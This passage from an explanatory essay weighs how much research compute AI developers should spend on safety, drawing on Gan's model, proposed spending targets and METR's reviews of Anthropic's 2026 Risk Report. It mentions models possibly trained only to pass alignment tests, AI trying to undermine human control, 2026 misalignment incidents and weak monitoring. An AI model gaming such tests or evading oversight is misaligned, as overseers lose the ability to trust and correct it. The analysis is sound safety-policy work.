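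- **Customers who gain little from extra service.** If each extra unit of service is worth much less than the one before, taking a lot from customers quickly becomes expensive. Gan notes that short-run estimates of how customers respond to prices point this way.

If the developer learns nothing from safety research, moving compute from capability research to safety raises the risk, because slowing down only adds months of exposure.

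The 75% again comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which gives its numbers "for the sake of example". The group also supposes that strict regulation could reduce the risk to around 40%. Gan interprets this as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start, then sets the productivity of safety research to match that reduction. How well safety research works in the model is therefore also a forecaster's judgment, and the fall from 75% to 51% follows partly from assuming that it works well.

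### Proposed targets

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues call on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, an amount they describe as comparable to funding for capabilities. They argue that many technical problems remain open and that more research may solve some of them. Without that progress, a developer must either risk building unsafe systems or fall behind less careful competitors.

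This is a reason to spend more, but it doesn't show why a third is better than a fifth or a half. The target also covers more kinds of work than Anthropic's 6% figure, including ethical use and defences against AI-enabled threats such as influence campaigns, so a developer could be closer to a third than its safety share suggests.

Gan's formula for learning gives a rough idea of what the target might achieve. If Anthropic raised safety work from 6% to a third of its research compute, safety researchers would have more than five times as many chips but would learn only about two thirds faster. Whether this is worth the cost again depends on the risk, since a gain that would be poor value at a risk of one in a million could be well worth it at 5%.

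The AI Futures Project proposes minimum shares of all compute, not just research compute. Developers would use at least 70% to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research. Safety would therefore get at least 83% of research compute. The proposal's main purpose is to slow capabilities. The group offers the 70% and 25% minimums as examples, and recommends a limit this severe around the time AI can fully automate software engineering, which its members' median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030.

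For now, it suggests trial minimums of 5% to 20% for safety. A regulator would start at around 5%, which would do little harm even if developers secretly used all of it for capabilities, and raise the minimum once the rules worked.

Companies would have to publish the results of this research and most of the code. The regulator wouldn't need to decide whether each project was safety work, because a company that used the compute for capabilities would pay the whole cost and share the benefits with its rivals. Publication would also let other developers use the safety findings. But a company might keep its best models and methods out of the experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less useful. The AI Futures Project would allow exceptions for code that reveals a model's design, and would let companies donate the compute to outside safety organisations instead.

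A fixed minimum can work reasonably well even when nobody knows how productive safety research will be. In Gan's main case, a constant share chosen in advance leaves the risk at most 0.15 percentage points higher than it would be under the best constant share chosen with full knowledge. But if safety work also advances capabilities, the gap can reach 5.9 percentage points, so finding out how much safety research speeds up capabilities would be particularly valuable.

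The Institute for Progress (IFP) prefers a conditional rule. Regulators would identify the kinds of automated AI research that could create severe risks and set thresholds for them. A developer that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move resources into safety research or into wider use of existing AI. The rule avoids paying for a large safety programme before the danger justifies it, but it works only if someone can measure the danger in time.

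None of these targets is based on an estimate of what the next dollar of safety work would achieve, and OpenAI's 20% pledge didn't come with one either. Targets can still be useful, since a regulator can check a percentage more easily than a judgment about efficiency.

### Whether more money would help now

A sceptic can accept that the stakes are enormous and still think that extra money would achieve little at present.

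One reason is a shortage of researchers. If every developer doubled its safety budget next month, the number of experienced researchers would stay about the same, and much of the money would go toward raising their pay.

This is a good argument against a sudden increase, but a weaker one against a steady rise that gives people time to enter the field. Money can also buy things other than researchers' time. The AI Futures Project points out that some safety research and better monitoring of models in use both need a lot of compute. AI agents can also do some of the research, although people still have to check their work.

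Unclear methods are a more serious difficulty. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled ways to measure whether increasingly powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may have only taught the models to do well on them. A developer that can't measure the danger can't easily tell which safety projects reduce it, and might spend an extra billion dollars improving a misleading score.

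The usual reply is that better measurement is itself worth funding. Good tests would make all later safety spending more effective, so the first money spent on them could have unusually high returns. But this funding doesn't guarantee success. Bengio and colleagues admit that the field may need breakthroughs and that technical work may not solve the problems in time, in which case they would turn to strict regulation rather than more research.

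Other safety work may have to wait for stronger models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub, considers most current language models fairly well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. If the hardest problems appear only in future systems, experiments on today's models may miss them. The AI Futures Project also thinks that extra time is worth more late in takeoff, when AI systems are capable enough to help with safety research.

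Gan's best plan instead puts most of the extra safety compute at the start. The two views differ mainly on how quickly safety research becomes more productive. In Gan's main case, its productivity stays constant, and everything researchers learn remains useful for stronger models. Productivity would have to rise more than threefold over the takeoff period for the efficient balance between safety and customers to shift towards later safety work. A threefold rise is plausible if AI systems become excellent safety researchers, but they would need to be trustworthy first.

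Waiting also has practical drawbacks, because a developer can save money for later but not chip time, and it can't build an experienced team in a few weeks. The AI Futures Project recommends trials now partly so that companies and regulators will know how to run a larger programme when they need one.

Developers already find some safety work worth a delay. Cotra reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed their reinforcement learning after a series of incidents with misaligned models in 2026. They presumably expected the extra time to help, which is some evidence against the view that no further safety work is worth doing yet.

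The three objections are strongest for research on how to control future systems and much weaker for work with known methods, such as reviewing suspicious transcripts or blocking requests for help with biological weapons. A developer could reasonably increase spending on known methods quickly and spending on research more slowly, a difference that a single target for the safety share would not capture.

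### Low risk from limited models

If current risks are low, developers might seem to be spending enough on safety already. Anthropic argues in its August 2026 *Risk Report* that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm from other kinds of misalignment.

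Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low as of July 2026, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

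The review was fairly brief, and the reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing. Examples the company withheld from the public version made the reviewers think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic's 6% estimate also dates from July, but the low risk that month is little evidence that 6% was enough. If, as the reviewers explained, the models were too limited to cause a catastrophe, the risk would have been low with a much smaller safety budget or a larger one. We therefore can't infer much from the outcome about what the last dollar of safety work achieved.

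Limited capabilities weaken the case for spending much more on preventing a catastrophe from those particular models, but not the case for research aimed at later models, because each advance in capability removes some of the protection. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its own argument that dangerous capabilities or tendencies could change suddenly with scale.

That protection may not last long. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on much more of the company's private data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.
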